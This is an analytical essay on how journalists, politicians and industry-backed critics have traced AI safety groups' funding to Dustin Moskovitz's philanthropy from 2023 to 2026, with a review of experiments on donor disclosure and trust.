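Critics of AI safety groups noticed the concentration of funding early, and steps to reduce it have barely changed what they write. From 2023 to 2026, journalists, a senator, a White House adviser and industry-funded campaigners traced the funding of one group after another to Moskovitz. When they found other donors, they usually assumed those donors belonged to the same network.

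### Politico's reports on Horizon and RAND

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. The three senators leading on AI for then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

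Politico also reported on funding for RAND, a large policy research organisation. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million to study AI risk and $10 million to study biosecurity, both to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. In the month of the first gift, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing plan for advanced AI to several people at another funder's policy network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the document wasn't final and said the gifts had no bearing on RAND's recommendations.

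This reporting established who paid whom and where the fellows worked, but not that Open Philanthropy had told any fellow what to write. A spokesperson for one senator said senior aides always supervised the senator's fellow.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, stressed that it was separate from Horizon and said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said candidates need not hold any particular worldview.

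Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked what portion of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. A limit on one funder's share of a group's funding helps most with questions like this. A director who can say "40%, and here are the others" gives the reporter something to check instead of only his word that the group is independent.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide who was behind them. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through an arm's-length foundation. Skaggs was objecting to the same separateness that Levine had cited as a defence.

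Four days after Politico's report, Fortune (2023) told its newsletter readers that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That was an exaggeration, since Politico had taken some of its facts from Horizon's and Open Philanthropy's own web pages. Open Philanthropy also published its grants to RAND. For a later $6 million gift, it listed the amount, the person who would decide how to spend it, the RAND centre he chose and the staff member who recommended it. But few people read grant databases, so a link that a funder has disclosed can still seem like a revelation to most readers.

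In December 2023, Politico again reported on RAND, writing that its researchers had been key influences on the requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI, according to VentureBeat's summary. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, built on this in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the committee published (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made in testimony. He demanded, among other things, the names of everyone whose work at RAND another organisation had paid for since January 2021.

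Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Politico had described ties through investments, a past grant, a marriage and a board seat, and Cruz's letter treated these as if they made Open Philanthropy a corporate subsidiary. Open Philanthropy's staff later gave a similar confusion with OpenAI as a reason for changing the organization's name.

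### A White House adviser and OpenAI's subpoenas

Eight days before the name change, Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups and traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She puts their combined spending at more than $1 billion and names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor.

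Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the donors' money had swayed the public. In it, 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap doesn't show what effect the donors had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than extinction, which suggests that the donors did not create the public's fears. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and sees enormous potential in the technology.

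OpenAI pursued the question of funding during its litigation with Elon Musk by subpoenaing at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The Decoder quoted OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary as saying the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". One target was Encode, which works on AI legislation. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* reprinted an account by Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, of a sheriff's deputy arriving at dinnertime with a subpoena for all his private communications about a California bill on transparency at AI companies.

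According to The Decoder, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the demands by saying that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Calvin said OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff simply cared about the issue. Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project received a nearly identical subpoena, denied ever taking Musk's money. In The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann found it "really hard" to see the relevance to the lawsuit. He said the groups would run up large legal bills whether they complied or fought.

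OpenAI said it was looking for ties to competitors in general, so a group that had replaced Moskovitz's money could still have received a subpoena. Publishing a complete list of donors would have easily answered O'Leary's question, but it would not have satisfied a demand for years of correspondence with journalists and legislators.

The subpoenas also make it harder for nonprofits to use the OpenAI Foundation as a new source of money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders have been uneasy about the foundation. A group that has just paid lawyers to resist OpenAI is unlikely to see OpenAI's foundation as a way to depend less on Good Ventures.

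### Humans First

The closest thing to an astroturfing accusation concerns Humans First, which launched as a nonpartisan social movement for regulating AI. In March 2026, the online newsletter The Dossier reported that the group's founders were staff at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. According to The Dossier, Sacks's post sharing the story drew over 21 million views, and Musk called the findings "troubling".

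Larger outlets then added documentary evidence, and Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) reported two of their findings. Fox News Digital had seen incorporation records that listed the center's staff as the group's first employees, and NBC News had reported that the center lent the group start-up money.

About a month after the first story, Humans First appointed Amy Kremer, a longtime Republican activist, as its chair. It announced that it would now organise only conservatives and that its progressive staff would form a separate group. The Dossier took this as an admission and called Kremer "window dressing" for Moskovitz's agenda.

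The records support part of this criticism. A small nonprofit supplied the first staff and a loan for a group that called itself a movement, and turnout was reportedly poor at five protests billed as huge. The evidence of a link to Moskovitz is much weaker. Coefficient Giving funded the center, and the center made the loan, but this doesn't show that Coefficient Giving's money paid for the loan or that its staff knew about it. Kremer may also be sincere, which would mean Humans First has at least one real conservative.

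Townhall also treated an Illinois Green Party chapter's help with a protest as proof of a hidden left-wing network. This is odd evidence, since the chapter might just dislike data centers.

### METR and the Anthropic shares

In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass criticised METR, which tests AI models and had just agreed to an eight-week evaluation inside Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described his post, which had drawn nearly 5 million views, but did not check its claims. Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that these organisations support METR, and that METR then reviews Anthropic favourably. He also claimed that the same money pays for alarming journalism through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

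Tarbell publicly acknowledges that Coefficient Giving had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says that donors don't control its reporting. METR says it has never taken payment for assessing a named company, though AI companies give it substantial free use of their models. It announced $71 million of new commitments over six months and says it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". Protos's account doesn't show that METR softened a review.

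Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit", and Berger wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. These replies address personal profit and where the shares are held, but Bass had complained that the couple's philanthropy profits, so moving the shares in early 2025 narrowed the accusation without ending it. The stake has also become harder to dismiss as it has grown in value. Forbes estimated that the couple had donated at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation.

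One commenter responded to Berger by citing Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei, a personal tie that share limits and pooled funds can't address.

### The accusers' money

Some of the accusers are much richer than the groups they accuse. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by technology executives and investors, had raised more than $140 million with its affiliates by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is close to the 2025 total of $157 million that Manifund attributes to all AI safety funders except Coefficient Giving. Obsolete reported that Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, hired a marketing agency that offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China.

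Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from September's wave of attacks and sorted them into nine lines of argument. He concluded that accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had produced and spread much of the material. He also found active critics with no known industry ties. He selected accounts that were already promoting these attacks, so his analysis can't be used to estimate what share of all criticism comes from industry. As the founder of the Midas Project, he was also one of the people under attack.

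Johnston conceded that safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny. He was right to concede this, because an accusation can be true even if someone paid for it. Some of the scrutiny comes from inside the field. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation, for using a type of nonprofit that obscures its donors. Transformer's main funder in 2025 was Open Philanthropy, so this is a small example of a grantee criticising its funder's allies.

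### Coverage before and after the new name

This comparison is a qualitative reading of the coverage. There are too few articles to support percentages, they aren't a random sample, and most of them are about a dispute.

Before November 2025, reporters generally introduced Open Philanthropy by naming Moskovitz. They still do that with Coefficient Giving.

| Coverage | Date | Name it used | Description of the funder |
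|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Financed mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Roytburg | November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Moskovitz's organisation |
| InfluenceWatch | February 2026 or later | Coefficient Giving, with former names | Part of Moskovitz and Tuna's network |
| Washington Examiner | April 2026 | Open Philanthropy, with the new name near the end | Funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna |
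| The Dossier | Spring 2026 | Coefficient Giving, with the former name | Moskovitz's |
| Semafor | September 2026 | Coefficient Giving, with former names | Mostly the couple's fortune |
| The Stanford Review | September 2026 or later | Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz's philanthropic organisation |

The Washington Examiner's April 2026 article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, reasonably used the old name, Open Philanthropy, because it covered events from 2021 and 2022. It reported that Matheny, then in the White House, had recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET, which Open Philanthropy largely funded. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. The article also acknowledged that ties to a think tank don't prove its donors dictated anyone's views.

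InfluenceWatch, a conservative research group's guide to nonprofits, seems to misdescribe Coefficient Giving's change of name. Its profile presents Coefficient Giving as branching off from an older coalition that carried on with Good Ventures, when it is the same organisation under a new name. Parts of the profile rely on figures from 2020. The profile makes clear whose money it is, but could leave readers unsure how many organisations there are.

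The new name may have stopped people from confusing the funder with OpenAI or George Soros's foundations, since none of the later articles does so. The funder is now associated with Anthropic instead. Semafor's interviewer told Berger that some people saw Coefficient Giving as the "Anthropic Foundation", and he answered that it definitely wasn't. In the same month, the headline of Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, presented the company, rather than Moskovitz, as the power behind the groups.

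The new name also did not end Coefficient Giving's relationship with effective altruism, and was unlikely to, because the organisation openly continued to fund the movement. When it announced the name, it said on the movement's forum that this relationship had not changed. Berger admitted to Semafor that the effective altruism label has "a lot of baggage", and The Next Web repeated the remark under the heading "The label problem".

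Critics rarely treated co-funders as independent. The clearest case is the Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which treats Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Longview and Macroscopic as parts of one effort to slow AI development. Encode's supporters included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, so a director worried about Good Ventures' dominance would say that Encode had found other backers. The student newspaper counted them as further evidence of coordination, because it regards Tallinn as an effective altruist too.

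Much of its case consists of old forum accounts, former jobs and past relationships. It also found that when the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. He had clearly arranged the interview in advance, but the timing doesn't show whether any donor was involved.

By contrast, Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) mentioned Moskovitz and Tallinn side by side, without attacking them, as two people who fund research into AI's dangers. Reporters who name the person have little need to mention his organisation by its old or new name.

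The critics object to a movement, so adding a second donor from it doesn't weaken their argument. Only a donor they don't expect to find there could, and even that may not work, because at least one critic found public money as suspect as a billionaire's. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) faulted METR for working with RAND, partly because RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government.

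### Experiments on hidden and disclosed donors

Hostile articles don't show whether legislators' aides trust a brief less when they know who paid for it. The closest experiments are on election advertising. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013) showed people an outside group's attack advertisement and varied the donor information they received. People tended to discount the advertisement when they knew more about the financial interests behind it.

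In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler also varied the sponsor. An attack worked better when it came from an unknown group than from a candidate, but disclosing the group's donors removed the advantage. People seem to give an unfamiliar group the benefit of the doubt until they learn who funds it.

In *Astroturfing Global Warming* (2011), Charles Cho and colleagues had students read websites written for the experiment. Those who read the astroturf sites became less certain about the causes of global warming than those who read the grassroots sites. But the two kinds of site also made different arguments, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the grassroots disguise.

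An older experiment is more relevant to the worry about discovered links. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau et al., 2007) found that companies could shift opinion through front groups with misleading names, but that exposing the deception turned opinion against the sponsor. *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (Zerback et al., 2021) found that fake grassroots comments could change readers' opinions, and that warning readers beforehand gave protection that faded within weeks.

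The most relevant study of policy staff is Carey Doberstein's *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2017). Doberstein asked government policy analysts in Canada to rate the credibility of research summaries, and switched the named source for some of them. The analysts trusted work more when it appeared to come from academics than from a think tank or advocacy group. This supports the idea that professionals judge research partly by who produced it, but the study did not vary who funded the author.

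None of these results applies directly to congressional staff or journalists. A voter who sees one advertisement from an unknown group has little else to judge it by, whereas an aide may have worked with a think tank for years and already know its donors. Disclosure could therefore matter less to the aide, or it could matter more because her senator would be embarrassed if a reporter found the donor first. Journalists have a different incentive, since an undisclosed donor gives them a story. No published experiment seems to have tested whether congressional staff or journalists respond differently to the same AI policy brief when they are told it has different funders.

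### Earning trust or hiding a donor

Outsiders who saw one donor behind the field were largely right, and defenders of the funders' steps make their best case when they start by admitting this. If Larkspur's director cuts Good Ventures' share of the institute's funding from 90% to 45%, she can publish a report that Good Ventures dislikes and, if the money stops, keep the institute open with fewer staff.

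On this view, a longer list of funders reflects a real change, and people who now see less dominance are right. Hostile coverage is a weak counterargument, because Sacks and Leading the Future would have little reason to drop a useful accusation just because METR had found another donor. The people worth persuading are aides and reporters who haven't made up their minds.

Critics can argue that the steps obscure the donor without accusing anyone of bad faith. Each new fund, adviser or nonprofit puts another name between Moskovitz and the work, and someone may later discover what is behind it. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND were large but declared, so RAND could at least point to the record. The Center for AI Safety's loan to Humans First became news because reporters uncovered it.

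Suppose a brief loses 10% of its influence with an aide if its cover says that Good Ventures paid for it, and 40% if the cover credits a pooled fund and she later learns that the money came from Good Ventures. Crediting the pooled fund preserves more influence on average only if the chance that she finds out is below 25%. These numbers are invented, but a similar threshold exists whenever being found out would reduce influence more than disclosing the funder. Weiss-Blatt, InfluenceWatch, The Dossier and OpenAI's lawyers are all looking for such connections, so a prominent policy group should expect someone to find out.

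If a critic discovered that Coefficient Giving's staff were behind a conservative donor's gift, the organization's own appeal could make the discovery more damaging. In it, Coefficient Giving openly advises that right-of-center groups benefit from "identifiably" right-of-center funders. The advice is sensible, but the critic could quote it as evidence that the arrangement was planned.

The two views imply different behaviour from grantees. If money from other donors lets a group refuse Good Ventures, groups with several large donors should be more likely than those that depend on Good Ventures to turn down its money, publish conclusions its advisers dislike, or keep operating after it stops funding them. If the extra donors mostly add names to the list of funders, the two kinds of group should behave alike.

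They should also differ on where the next stories will come from. When a reporter learns about a shared donor from a grantee's website, the grantee has disclosed the link. If reporters keep finding such links in incorporation records, tax filings and court papers instead, the steps have made the money harder to see. The record so far is mixed. Tarbell acknowledged its main funder itself, while incorporation records revealed Humans First's early staff.

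An experiment could settle part of the argument. Researchers could give three groups of congressional aides the same policy brief with different funding notes. The first group's note would name only Good Ventures, and the second's would name Good Ventures and four independent donors. The third's would name five donors, but a week later the aides would learn that two of the donors had passed along Good Ventures' money. Both sides would probably expect the second group to trust the brief most, but they would disagree about the third. Someone who thinks the steps obscure the donor would expect the third group to end up trusting the brief less than the first.
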